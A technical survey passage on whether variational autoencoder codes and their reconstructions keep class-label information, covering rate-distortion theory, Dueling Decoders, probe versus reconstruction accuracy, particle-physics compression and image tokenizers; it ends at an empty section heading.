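The best k for MNIST was 30. With this k, a rate of 8 nats requires σ = 1.19, so the noise is slightly larger than the signal. The outputs of untrained networks with random weights were also probed, to find out how much of the result the architecture alone could explain. These outputs have no noise, so their rate has no limit.

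On MNIST, one β-VAE with an autoregressive decoder kept nearly all of the label information at a rate of about 8 nats. Models with pixel-independent decoders generally did so at rates of about 17 nats and above. They did better than random discarding and noisy PCA, and better than the untrained convolutional network, even though its rate was unlimited. Their label distortion was within 0.05 nats of the lowest achieved by a classifier trained on the uncompressed images.

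The effect was much weaker on Omniglot. When the label was the alphabet, most models were close to the random-discard line or worse, and only a few, with rates near 10 nats, kept somewhat more label information than random discarding would. Models with an autoregressive decoder and a fixed Gaussian marginal did about as well as noisy PCA. Results were somewhat better when the label was the individual character, but still far from those on MNIST. Characters from one alphabet need not look alike, which may be why compression didn't preferentially keep information about the alphabet. The character label's entropy can be as high as 7.4 nats, so a 10-nat code that captures it has little room for anything else.

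### Why the decoder matters

Pixel-independent decoders usually gave lower label distortions than autoregressive ones, and Fertig and colleagues offer a likely reason. If the decoder treats pixels as independent once the code is fixed, the distortion is

$$D = \sum_i H(X_i) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i|z)\,\|\,d(x_i|z)\right)\right] - \sum_i I(X_i;Z)$$

The first sum depends only on the data, and the KL terms measure how far the decoder's predictions for each pixel are from the best possible ones. The encoder can reduce the distortion mainly through the last sum, which counts the same information again for every pixel it helps to predict. For example, if one bit in the code determines 100 pixels that would otherwise each be equally likely to be black or white, it lowers the distortion by 100 bits. A bit that determines only one such pixel lowers it by 1 bit but adds the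 same amount to the rate, so training at low rates favours encoding properties that affect many pixels.

The shape of a digit is a global property, but so are its slant and stroke width. The argument therefore explains why a code would hold global information, and only indirectly why it would hold the label.

An autoregressive decoder can predict most of the 100 linked pixels from the first few. Its lowest achievable distortion is H(X|Z), which falls by one bit for each bit of information Z carries about the image, whether that bit concerns 100 pixels or one. The ideal objective therefore neither favours nor penalises shape relative to detail, and the model that did best at 8 nats had an autoregressive decoder.

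### Dueling decoders

Seybold and colleagues built a training method on this difference in 2019. They trained an encoder with two decoders at once, an autoregressive decoder d based on the PixelCNN++ architecture and an auxiliary decoder d′, which was pixel-independent in most experiments. Training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(x|z) + \lambda\log d'(x|z)\right] - \beta R$$

After training, they removed the auxiliary decoder and evaluated the remaining network as an ordinary VAE. They called the method Dueling Decoders and compared it with each type of decoder alone.

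They used four datasets of small images, each with ten classes. Stochastic MNIST turns each pixel black or white at random, with probabilities that depend on its brightness, while Thresholded MNIST applies a fixed cut-off. The other two are greyscale MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. For each dataset and decoder, Seybold and colleagues report the configuration with the highest MLP-probe accuracy among those with a rate below 10 nats. The figures are averages over three training runs:

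| Dataset | Decoder | Rate (nats) | Distortion + rate (nats) | MLP-probe accuracy | Label distortion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MNIST | Autoregressive | 8.6 | 83.2 | 48% | 1.34 |
| | Pixel-independent | 6.9 | 136.7 | 81% | 0.65 |
| | Dueling | 9.3 | 81.3 | 91% | 0.31 |
| Thresholded MNIST | Autoregressive | 8.0 | 60.6 | 58% | 1.07 |
| | Pixel-independent | 7.0 | 130.4 | 82% | 0.59 |
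| | Dueling | 7.9 | 56.4 | 92% | 0.27 |
| Greyscale MNIST | Autoregressive | 7.3 | 560.1 | 42% | 1.52 |
| | Pixel-independent | 7.9 | 891.6 | 79% | 0.58 |
| | Dueling | 9.8 | 564.6 | 88% | 0.41 |
| Fashion MNIST | Autoregressive | 8.2 | 1492.2 | 78% | 0.63 |
| | Pixel-independent | 9.3 | 1995.3 | 71% | 0.82 |
| | Dueling | 8.8 | 1495.1 | 72% | 0.79 |

On Stochastic MNIST, the standard training loss (distortion plus rate) was 83.2 for the autoregressive model and 81.3 for the dueling model, but the probe's accuracy was 48% on the autoregressive model's codes and 91% on the dueling model's. The pixel-independent model's loss was more than 50 nats higher than either, yet the probe was 81% accurate on its codes. On greyscale MNIST, the autoregressive model had the lowest loss and the lowest probe accuracy.

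The rate doesn't explain the differences either. On Thresholded MNIST, the autoregressive and dueling models had almost the same rate, about 8 nats, but by the cross-entropy bound their codes held at least 1.23 and 2.03 nats of label information respectively. These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that the autoregressive model's codes held less. But those codes had only two dimensions, so an MLP probe with two hidden layers is unlikely to have missed much of their label information.

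The dueling model's codes had 16 dimensions, so the decoder wasn't the only difference. The autoregressive models on the three versions of MNIST also used a β of 0.1 instead of 1, because their rate collapsed to nearly zero at β = 1. Code size alone can't explain their low scores, because the pixel-independent models on these datasets also had two-dimensional codes and their accuracy was about 80%.

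Another experiment on Thresholded MNIST kept the architecture and changed only the training objective. With β = 1, the autoregressive model had a rate of 0.97 nats, which would allow an accuracy of up to 68%, but the probe reached only 14%. Lowering β to 0.1 raised accuracy to 93% and the rate to 31.7 nats. Two other methods reached 92% at much lower rates: the dueling objective at 8.1 nats, and KL annealing, which phases in the KL penalty gradually and which Bowman and colleagues had used on text, at 9.2 nats. At rates of about 10 nats, accuracy was 81% with free bits, which exempts an initial allowance of rate from the penalty, and 53% with Penalty-VAE, which penalises departures from a target rate.

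Seybold and colleagues also switched off the auxiliary term at different points in training. The models kept using their codes and converged to similar values of the ELBO, but with different rates and distortions. So models can be stable solutions of the ordinary objective whether their codes carry a lot of information or a little.

### Which auxiliary task works

If a pixel-independent decoder helps because it rewards global information, an auxiliary task that needs no spatial information should help less. Seybold and colleagues tested this on Thresholded MNIST with four tasks. In each case they also trained a classifier directly on the quantity that the auxiliary decoder had to reconstruct:

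| What the auxiliary decoder reconstructs | Rate (nats) | MLP-probe accuracy on codes | Classifier accuracy on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary decoder | 8.0 | 58% | – |
| Each pixel | 9.8 | 94% | 99% |
| Local changes in brightness | 9.4 | 91% | 99% |
| Brightness histogram of each row and column | 9.0 | 82% | 90% |
| Brightness histogram of the whole image | 8.1 | 50% | 32% |

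In a black-and-white image, the overall histogram gives only the number of white pixels. That number is a weak clue to the digit, and reconstructing it did not improve the codes. The order of the tasks is nearly the same in both accuracy columns, so a classifier trained on the target could help researchers choose a task. Training it would require labels, though, which removes some of the appeal of an unsupervised method. An overall histogram corresponds to the bag-of-words decoder that earlier work used for text. Seybold and colleagues conclude that images and text call for different auxiliary tasks, but all their experiments were on images.

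The Fashion MNIST results don't favour their method. The plain autoregressive model did not always collapse there, and when it didn't, its codes gave 78% accuracy, against 72% for the dueling model. With three runs each, the difference wasn't statistically significant. When they enlarged the autoregressive decoder, the model had the lowest loss on this dataset but the least informative codes. Its loss fell from 1492.2 to 1473.3 and its accuracy from 78% to 49%, though memory limits meant they had to train it with smaller batches. An enlarged dueling model had a loss of 1480.2 and an accuracy of 68%.

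The models were also chosen by their probe scores, so the figures describe each decoder's best configuration instead of a typical one, and they are optimistic because the same score was used for selection and reporting. The search covered 12 configurations for each single decoder and 24 for the dueling model because of its extra parameter λ, so the dueling model had more chances to score well by luck. It is also unclear whether the probes were trained on training or test images. These problems could not plausibly produce a gap of 43 percentage points, as on Stochastic MNIST, but smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

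### More complex images and higher rates

On more complex images, autoregressive decoders can lead to codes that predict labels better. Zhang and colleagues trained four VAEs on CIFAR-10, with decoders ranging from pixel-independent to fully autoregressive. Across the series, the rate (which they call mutual information) fell from 185 to 48, while the accuracy of a nonlinear probe on the mean codes rose from 58% to 75%. In their MNIST models, the rate fell from 50 to 11, and accuracy on single sampled codes also fell, from 97% to 89%.

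Like Chen and colleagues, they argue that a decoder that can model texture leaves the code free for global features. A pixel-independent decoder needs the code to hold both texture and global features, and on CIFAR-10 a 64-dimensional code was too small for that. But the CIFAR-10 probes used mean codes, so the comparison may make models with noisy encoders look better than they are.

They also followed the autoregressive model through training. Its rate soon dropped below 5, close to posterior collapse. Between epochs 100 and 1,000, the rate and the probe's accuracy both rose, while the loss fell by only about 0.2 bits per dimension. That is about 600 bits over the 3,072 colour values of an image, compared with 3.3 bits for the label, so label information can account for only about half a percent of the improvement.

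A higher rate sometimes lowers a linear probe's error. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained β-VAEs on images of 1 to 50 black squares, with target rates from 50 to 5,000 nats. They fitted a linear regression to the codes to estimate the number of squares. The error fell steadily as the target rate rose, following a power law with a constant offset, and averaged 1.71 squares at 5,000 nats.

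The number of squares has an entropy of at most ln 50 = 3.9 nats, so even the 50-nat code had almost 13 times the capacity needed to store it. Yet the 50-nat model did badly, and low-capacity models systematically underestimated large numbers. The researchers estimated that recording the position and size of every item in the fullest images takes about 511 nats, and encoding these details improves reconstruction whether or not they reveal the count. Since the readout was linear, part of the error may also come from information in the codes that linear regression could not extract.

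In *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks*, Miguet, Dupraz and Mary (2026) trained two kinds of VAE at many rates on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then trained a multilayer classifier on the codes. Reconstruction quality improved as the rate increased, but accuracy peaked at around 30 bits for both VAEs and then declined to a lower plateau. The label requires only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. At that rate, a network that classified each image before compression, and so had to transmit only its guess, reached an accuracy of about 80%.

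Miguet and colleagues conclude that training for reconstruction made the high-rate codes harder for a standard classifier to learn from. The decline in accuracy could also reflect a real loss of label information, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also analyse a simpler case in which label information demonstrably goes missing. The label is binary, and each coordinate of the input is Gaussian within a class, with a mean that may depend on the class. For a Gaussian encoder that minimises squared reconstruction error, the rate allotted to coordinate i is

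$$R_i = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_i)}{\theta}\right)$$

where θ is the error tolerated in each coordinate. As the total rate shrinks, θ rises, and the coordinates with the smallest variance drop out first. An encoder designed for the label would instead drop the coordinates whose class means are closest together relative to the variance within each class.

In a simple example, the input has two coordinates, A and B. A has a variance of 100 and the same mean in both classes. B has means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.25 within each class, so its total variance is 1.25, and the class can be predicted from B with 97.7% accuracy. An encoder trained for reconstruction uses its first ½ ln(100/1.25) = 2.19 nats to encode only A. At that rate, the reconstruction captures 97.5% of the total variance, but the code contains no information about the label, even though the rate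 is about three times the label's entropy of 0.69 nats.

The best model for one purpose may not be the best for another. *Trading Information between Latents* reports results for 441 VAEs per dataset and architecture, each with two layers of codes and a different pair of penalties on the two layers' rates. The settings that gave the best reconstructions, the best generated images and the best classification differed widely. Label information in the upper code depended mainly on that code's rate. On CIFAR-10, a nonlinear classifier reached at most 53% accuracy from the upper code and 46% from the lower one, even though the lower code contained more information about the image.

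### Estimating label information without a probe

Applied work often still relies on accuracy alone. *Just CaloCHILL* (2026) studies VAE codes for simulated particle showers, and uses linear discriminant analysis to predict from a shower's mean code which of nine energies it has. The accuracy can be compared across codes of different sizes, but not directly with the rate, because it doesn't give the label information in nats.

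Murphy and colleagues estimate label information directly from the encoder's distributions, with no classifier to train. They treat the label as a second code for the same images and use the identity

$$I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y) - I(X;Y,Z)$$

Each term on the right is information about the image, which is easier to estimate because the encoder's distributions are known. For a fast estimate, they take N images and calculate how much the distributions of each pair overlap:

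$$B_{ij} = \int \sqrt{e(z|x_i)\,e(z|x_j)}\,dz, \qquad I(X;Z) \ge -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j B_{ij}\right)$$

The overlap B is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no codes. For the label, B is 1 if two images belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. For the code and label together, B is the product of the two overlaps. The estimate of I(X;Z) cannot exceed ln N, which is 6.9 nats for the 1,000 images they used, so it suits single coordinates better than whole codes. For whole codes, they used a slower sampling method that compares each code with the encoder's distributions for the entire dataset.

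With this approach, they compared the individual coordinates of 50 β-VAEs trained on the same data. On Fashion MNIST, one piece of information that recurred across models distinguished shoes from clothing. Three of the ten classes are shoes, so knowing whether an item is a shoe supplies at most 0.61 of the label's 2.30 nats. On a dataset of rendered cars, the β-VAEs consistently divided the information into the same seven pieces, but these didn't match the factors labeled in the dataset. Three of them mixed the camera's position with the car's identity.

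The method avoids the risk of a poor probe, but it measures information about a fixed set of images. Most of the whole codes for the car dataset distinguished all of its nearly 18,000 images, so they determined every label in the set, whether or not a classifier could use them to learn a rule that works on new images.

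## Whether a reconstruction keeps the label of its input

A probe classifies the code itself, but people who use an autoencoder to compress or generate images usually see only what the decoder makes of it. Whether a reconstructed 7 is still a 7 needs its own measurement, and Seybold and colleagues make it as follows:

1. Train a classifier on real training images and their labels, and check it on real test images.
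2. Encode each test image and draw a code from e(z|x).
3. Decode the code into a new image, x′.
4. Classify x′.
5. Count how often the answer matches the label of the original image.

Reconstruction accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a classifier assigns the same label as their input. The classifiers in these experiments correctly labelled more than 98% of real test images from each version of MNIST and 94% of those from Fashion MNIST. These figures are in practice the upper limit on reconstruction accuracy, because perfect copies would score no higher. The classifiers labelled 300 reconstructions from each VAE, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points at an accuracy of 80%.

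This test accepts a blurred picture of the right digit and rejects a sharp picture of the wrong one, even when the wrong digit has the lower pixel error. Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and changing 20 pixels from black to white turns a 3 into an 8, which gives a squared error of 20. Blurring the 3 so that 150 pixels along the edges of its strokes change by 0.4 each gives a squared error of 24, though the digit is still recognizable as a 3.

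Real compression software can also change what an image shows. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) includes a photograph in which a neural compression method changed the number 2264-7668 into a legible 2254-7664. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so a viewer could at least see that they were unreliable. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) reports that restored images with invented structures scored higher on three standard measures of image quality than slightly blurred but correct ones.

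Pixel fidelity sometimes tracks whether a reconstruction keeps its label. *Improved Variational Inference in Discrete VAEs using Error Correcting Codes* (Martínez-García, Villacrés and colleagues, 2024) reports both reconstruction accuracy and peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error, for twelve VAEs with binary codes on Fashion MNIST. The two measures rank the models in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. But these VAEs shared one basic architecture and differed mainly in the length and redundancy of their codes, so the comparison provides little evidence about models whose decoders work differently.

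### What the data processing inequality rules out

The decoder adds a step to the chain from label to code, which becomes Y → X → Z → X′. By the data processing inequality,

$$I(Y;X') \;\le\; I(Y;Z) \;\le\; I(Y;X)$$

This holds only if the decoder receives nothing about the image except the code. When researchers compute an autoregressive decoder's distortion, the decoder predicts each pixel using the true preceding pixels, but when it reconstructs an image, it uses the pixels it has already generated instead. The top half of a real 7 is a strong hint about the bottom half, whatever the code contains. So distortion can be low even when the model's reconstructions show the wrong digit.

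Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove for two classes that processing a signal cannot lower the smallest possible error rate. That rate stays the same as long as the processing never gives the same output for two inputs that the best classifier would assign to different classes. A reconstruction can therefore lose much detail without becoming harder to classify.

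None of this orders the accuracies of particular classifiers trained on finite data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study two equally frequent Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means +μ and −μ and noise variance σ² in every direction. Their classifier estimates each mean from N labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. With S = ‖μ‖²/σ², its error rate in high dimensions is approximately

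$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. Now project the data onto fewer dimensions but keep the direction that separates the classes. S is unchanged and d falls, so the error falls too. With S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 cuts the error from 26% to 20%, although the best possible error is 6.7% both before and after. The projection adds no label information. It removes noise that the classifier would otherwise need more labelled examples to average out, and Turgeman and Tirer show that unlabelled data are enough to learn it.

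A decoder also learns from unlabelled data, and it can transform codes in ways that a linear probe cannot. If the classes form tangled clusters in code space, the decoder may still turn the codes into recognisable digits, which a classifier trained on real images then identifies easily. Decoding and then classifying can therefore beat a linear probe on the same codes without violating the inequality.

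### Reconstruction accuracy and probe accuracy

This happened in most of the models that Seybold and colleagues tested. The table covers the low-rate models from the comparison of decoders in the previous section:

| Dataset | Decoder | Linear probe on codes | Classifier on reconstructions | MLP probe on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MNIST | Autoregressive | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| | Pixel-independent | 55% | 73% | 81% |
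| | Dueling | 72% | 79% | 91% |
| Thresholded MNIST | Autoregressive | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| | Pixel-independent | 62% | 81% | 82% |
| | Dueling | 70% | 88% | 92% |
| Greyscale MNIST | Autoregressive | 27% | 37% | 42% |
| | Pixel-independent | 51% | 78% | 79% |
| | Dueling | 58% | 79% | 88% |
| Fashion MNIST | Autoregressive | 52% | 76% | 78% |
| | Pixel-independent | 54% | 56% | 71% |
| | Dueling | 47% | 69% | 72% |

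Reconstruction accuracy was never below the linear probe's accuracy and never above the MLP probe's. Seybold and colleagues also calculated r², the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit to the other explains. The r² between reconstruction accuracy and MLP-probe accuracy was 0.93 on Fashion MNIST and 0.98 to 0.99 on the three versions of MNIST. With the linear probe it was lower, from 0.80 to 0.90.

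These correlations are high partly because the models varied so much. A collapsed model scores about 10% on both measures and a high-rate model can exceed 90% on both, so a line through such extremes fits well even if one measure poorly predicts the other among models with similar scores. On Fashion MNIST, for example, the pixel-independent and dueling models differed by one percentage point in MLP probe accuracy but by 13 in reconstruction accuracy.

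On average, reconstruction accuracy was 88% of the MLP probe's accuracy, with a standard deviation of 11 points, and the linear probe's accuracy was 77% of the MLP probe's, with a standard deviation of 15. These figures are ratios of accuracies, although Seybold and colleagues describe them as shares of the semantic information in the code. For example, the dueling model's two accuracies on Stochastic MNIST, 79% and 91%, have a ratio of 87%, but the corresponding lower bounds on label information from Fano's inequality, 1.33 and 1.80 nats, have a ratio of 74%.

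The ratio of reconstruction accuracy to probe accuracy is misleading when both are near chance. One collapsed model on Thresholded MNIST had an MLP-probe accuracy of 14% and a reconstruction accuracy of 11%, so by this measure its decoder retained 79% of the information. But random guessing gives 10%, so there was almost no information to retain.

Even so, how often these models' reconstructions kept the label tracked how much label information the MLP probe found. The ELBO and distortion tracked neither. On Stochastic MNIST, the pixel-independent model had by far the highest loss, yet its reconstructions kept the digit twice as often as the autoregressive model's. The dueling model's reconstructions kept it most often, at nearly the same loss as the autoregressive model. On Fashion MNIST, the enlarged autoregressive model had a low loss but a reconstruction accuracy of only 43%.

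### How the two can part

A code may contain label information that the decoder doesn't use. An ordinary VAE is unlikely to keep such unused information, since it adds to the rate without reducing distortion. The problem is more likely in a dueling model, because its encoder may have stored information that only the auxiliary decoder learned to use. This could explain the dueling model's 12-point gap between probe and reconstructions on Stochastic MNIST.

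But there would be a gap even with an ideal decoder, because a decoder that samples doesn't always choose the likeliest class. Suppose a code leaves a 70% chance that the digit was a 7 and a 30% chance that it was a 1. The best probe always answers 7 and is right 70% of the time. An ideal sampling decoder draws a 7 in 70% of cases and a 1 in the other 30%, so its digit matches the original with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general,

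$$\text{best probe: } \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_y p(y|z)\right], \qquad \text{ideal sampling decoder: } \mathbb{E}_z\left[\sum_y p(y|z)^2\right]$$

and the second quantity is never larger than the first. If the best probe is 91% accurate on ten classes, an ideal decoder may keep the digit as little as 0.91² + 0.09²/9 = 83% of the time. Sampling could thus account for 8 of the 12 points, and the rest is not much more than the variation between training runs.

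When the code doesn't identify the class, a powerful decoder may produce a typical example of the wrong class. Kim and colleagues caused this kind of error deliberately by making a restoration network invent anatomy in chosen regions of artificially degraded brain scans. In one version of the procedure, the altered images, when degraded again, matched the starting scans more closely than ordinary restorations did, with a mean squared error of 0.003 against 0.006. Two experts who saw the altered images mixed with ordinary restorations told them apart only 50.5% of the time. A reconstruction can therefore be wrong even when it is consistent with everything in the code and convinces specialists.

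The encoder may also cause the mistake. In the VAEs that Martínez-García and colleagues trained, the encoder outputs a probability for each possible binary code. They recalculated reconstruction accuracy using only images whose most likely code had a probability above 0.4. In the plain models, this raised accuracy by less than half a point, because the encoder often assigned high probability to a code that decodes to the wrong type of clothing. In models that repeat every bit so that the encoder can correct its errors, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points. We therefore can't tell from a wrong reconstruction alone whether the encoder or the decoder lost the label.

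Finally, the classifier may fail on reconstructions that people would recognise, because these differ from its training images. A decoder that samples each pixel independently produces speckle that photographs of clothes don't have. That may be why the pixel-independent model on Fashion MNIST has the largest gap in the table, 71% for the MLP probe and 56% for the reconstructions. The accuracies alone don't show whether the gap comes from this speckle or from a real loss of information.

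### Controls

Retraining the classifier can show whether the gap to the MLP probe comes from the original classifier or the decoder. One reconstructs the training images, gives each reconstruction the label of its original, trains a new classifier on these pairs and tests it on reconstructions of the test images. As with a probe, H(Y) minus the new classifier's cross-entropy is a lower bound on label information, here I(Y;X′). If the new classifier closes the gap, the original classifier was the cause. If a large gap remains after thorough training, the decoder has probably lost label information.

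But the retrained classifier cannot replace the original one, which was trained on real images. If a decoder turned every 7 into a 1 and every 1 into a 7, the original classifier would get all of these wrong, whereas the retrained one would learn the swap and get them all right. Both scores are worth reporting, because the retrained classifier measures the label information in the reconstructions and the original tests whether each one still looks like a member of its input's class.

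A table of original labels against predicted labels helps to diagnose errors. A decoder that falls back on one typical class produces too many images of that class, and one that swaps two classes produces two large entries off the diagonal. Another easy check is to blur real test images, or add noise to them, until they resemble the reconstructions. If the classifier's accuracy drops about as much on these images, even though people can still label them, its errors on reconstructions are little evidence of a problem with the decoder.

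Joint tables are useful even when reconstruction is perfect. Perfect reconstruction establishes that the code contains all the label information in the image, by the data processing inequality, but not that a region of code space named "7" decodes to a 7. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, proves this with a pair of VAEs whose code space is a square divided into a grid. One naming scheme, on the encoder's side, numbers each cell by its row, and another, on the decoder's side, by its column. The two numbers agree only on the diagonal, where the first VAE places all its data and the second places none. Both VAEs reconstruct every input perfectly and have the same ELBO for every example. In five VAEs trained on MNIST, with one scheme fitted to the encoder's means and the other to decoded images, the two schemes agreed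 for 77% of encoded test data.

### Compressed particle collisions

*Machine-Learning Compression for Particle Physics Discoveries* (Collins, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used retrained classifiers from the start. The Large Hadron Collider produces about 40 million collisions a second, but its main experiments can record only thousands of them in full. The paper proposed using a β-VAE to store compressed versions of more collisions. The model represents up to 50 particles by a 256-dimensional code, and its reconstruction error roughly measures how much momentum must be moved, and how far, to turn the reconstructed collision into the original. The networks receive β as an input, so one trained model covers a range of compression levels.

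They trained the VAE only on simulated collisions that follow the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics. They then used it to compress and reconstruct collisions from two hypothetical new processes that both produce pairs of muons, and trained a classifier to tell the two processes apart from the reconstructions. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random collision from one process above a random collision from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier given only the two most energetic muons reached 0.71, so the muons alone distinguish the processes poorly.

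When β was above 1, neither the 256 coordinates nor the reconstructions were informative. The AUC rose as β fell from 1 to 0.01, then levelled off. The VAE stopped learning finer structure at about the same point, which suggests that the compression limited the AUC more than the classifier did. Collins and colleagues had rescaled each collision by its total momentum, which alone gives an AUC of 0.84, so the classifier had to rely on the pattern of particles.

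The result addresses the worry that the decoder produces typical but wrong content. The VAE had seen neither process in training, and if its decoder had replaced unfamiliar collisions with typical Standard Model ones, the classifier would have done no better than chance. The result doesn't show that the reconstructions could be mistaken for real collisions of the right kind, because the classifier was trained on reconstructions. Collins and colleagues also didn't train a probe on the codes, so how much information the decoder loses is unknown.

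*OmniJet-α* (2024) compresses jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into sequences of discrete codes. It trains the same classifiers to distinguish ten types of jet, once on the originals and once on the reconstructions. Accuracy on the reconstructions improved with the number of available codes, but even with 8,192 it remained below accuracy on the originals. *Precision Tokenization for Multi-Modal Data in High Energy Physics* (2026) instead trains a classifier on the codes. It reports background rejection, a measure of how well a classifier excludes unwanted jets. At 60 bits per particle track, the classifier kept 73% to 93% of the background rejection achieved with the uncompressed features. Any loss there arises before decoding. Training classifiers on the originals, codes and reconstructions from one model would show how much of the loss comes from the encoder and how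 much from the decoder.

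## Reconstruction fidelity and label information in image tokenizers and sparse autoencoders

Miguet and colleagues showed that an encoder that minimises squared error drops the coordinates with the lowest variance first, even if they determine the label. This can easily happen with images, because lighting and background often contribute far more to pixel error than the details that distinguish one kind of object from another.

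### Why pixel error can neglect the label

Consider an image of just two pixels. Both share a background brightness b, which varies between images as a standard Gaussian. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it makes one pixel slightly lighter and the other slightly darker:

$$x_1 = b + 0.1y, \qquad x_2 = b - 0.1y$$

The difference between the pixels is 0.2y, so the image determines the label. Now suppose a linear autoencoder has to compress each image to one number. It projects the image onto a unit vector w and rebuilds it as (w·x)w. If θ is the angle between w and the direction in which both pixels brighten together, the average squared error is

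$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = 0.02 + 1.98\sin^2\theta$$

The error is smallest, 0.02, at θ = 0°, where the code depends only on b. The reconstruction then keeps 99% of the variance but gives both pixels the same brightness, and the code contains no label information. At θ = 90° the code identifies the label perfectly, but the error is 2.00.

The best linear autoencoder with k-dimensional codes keeps the k directions of highest variance, as PCA does. A nonlinear encoder could pack both b and y into one real number. But including the label in the code would reduce the error by at most 0.02, or 1% of the total variance, so training would reward this only slightly.

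Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that natural images resemble this example. They projected TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, onto some of its principal directions and trained an image classifier on the result. Test accuracy was 45% with the highest-variance directions, which accounted for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which accounted for only 20%.

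The two sets of directions overlap, since their shares of pixel variance add up to more than 100%. The low-variance set also contains far more directions, because variance falls steeply from one direction to the next. So the experiment shows that a subspace's share of pixel variance is a poor guide to its label information, but not that a typical low-variance direction is more informative than a typical high-variance one.

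The mismatch between reconstruction and classification depends on the images. For linear models, Balestriero and LeCun derived a measure of how well the leading principal components predict the labels, and applied it to seven datasets. On images without a background, reconstruction and classification were already well aligned when the code was a fifth the size of the input. Alignment was worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has similar images but fewer classes. On TinyImageNet, alignment grew only in proportion to code size. MNIST digits have no background, which may be one reason a β-VAE trained by Fertig and colleagues could keep nearly all the label information at about 8 nats.

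A large enough autoencoder can also learn the low-variance directions, but it learns them late in training. Balestriero and LeCun tracked the reconstructions of deep autoencoders and found that the high-variance directions became accurate first, while the low-variance ones followed exponentially more slowly. This would explain why codes can keep improving for classification long after the reconstructions look good.

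They also showed that reconstruction error doesn't determine probe accuracy. They trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained one autoencoder in each pair only to reconstruct images, and the other with an added classification loss from a linear classifier attached to its code. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, yet probe accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The gap was also large with a nonlinear probe, so the codes didn't differ only in linear separability. Since the better network was trained with labels, the experiment doesn't show how to obtain such codes without them.

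One possible way is to hide parts of the input and train the network to reconstruct the whole image, as masked autoencoders do. In the linear analysis, masking improved the alignment on CIFAR-100, especially for small codes, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the input provably had no effect. But the best mask size varied between datasets, and most forms of masking made the alignment worse on images of Arabic digits.

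### Image tokenizers

An image tokenizer is an autoencoder whose codes an image generator learns to produce. Researchers train the tokenizer, freeze it, and then train the generator, often a diffusion model, on the codes of real images. To make a new picture, the generator produces a code and the tokenizer's decoder turns it into pixels. In a common format, the code for a 256 × 256 image is a 16 × 16 grid with 32 numbers at each position, or 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 196,608 colour values in the image.

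Papers on tokenizers usually measure quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A pretrained classifier computes features for every image, and the FID is the distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set. Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares original images with their reconstructions, and generation FID (gFID) compares real images with generated ones. Lower is better for both. Papers usually measure label information by the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where random guessing gives 0.1%.

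SD-VAE, the tokenizer of the original latent diffusion models, learned mainly by reconstructing images. Many newer designs borrow from a vision foundation model, a large network such as DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 that has already learned features useful for recognition. VA-VAE trains its own encoder but adds a loss that pulls the codes towards DINOv2's features. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VFM-VAE*, instead froze SigLIP 2 and trained a small network to compress its features into codes, along with a new decoder. They compared the three:

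| Tokenizer | rFID | Linear-probe accuracy | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% | 7.13 |
| VA-VAE | 0.30 | 31.9% | 5.14 |
| VFM-VAE | 0.52 | 43.2% | 3.80 |

Compared with VA-VAE, VFM-VAE had better probe accuracy and generation but worse reconstruction. SD-VAE was worst on all three measures, so good reconstruction doesn't always come at the expense of probe accuracy. Its generation was worst even though its generator trained for 80 epochs and the others for 64. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the vision model, because VA-VAE and VFM-VAE used different vision models.

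SD-VAE's codes may contain label information that the linear probe, at 8% accuracy, fails to extract. Bi and colleagues also report the Inception Score of the reconstructions. The logarithm of this score is the mutual information between an image and a class drawn from a pretrained classifier's predicted probabilities. The scores were 212, 214 and 214, or about 5.4 nats for each tokenizer, out of a possible 6.9. The Inception Score doesn't check whether the predicted class matches the original image. But if the reconstructions are faithful enough for the classifier to recognise most of the objects correctly, the codes must contain at least as much label information as the classifier used. Most of the gap between 8% and 43% is then probably due to how easily a linear probe can extract the label.

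### Designs that keep both

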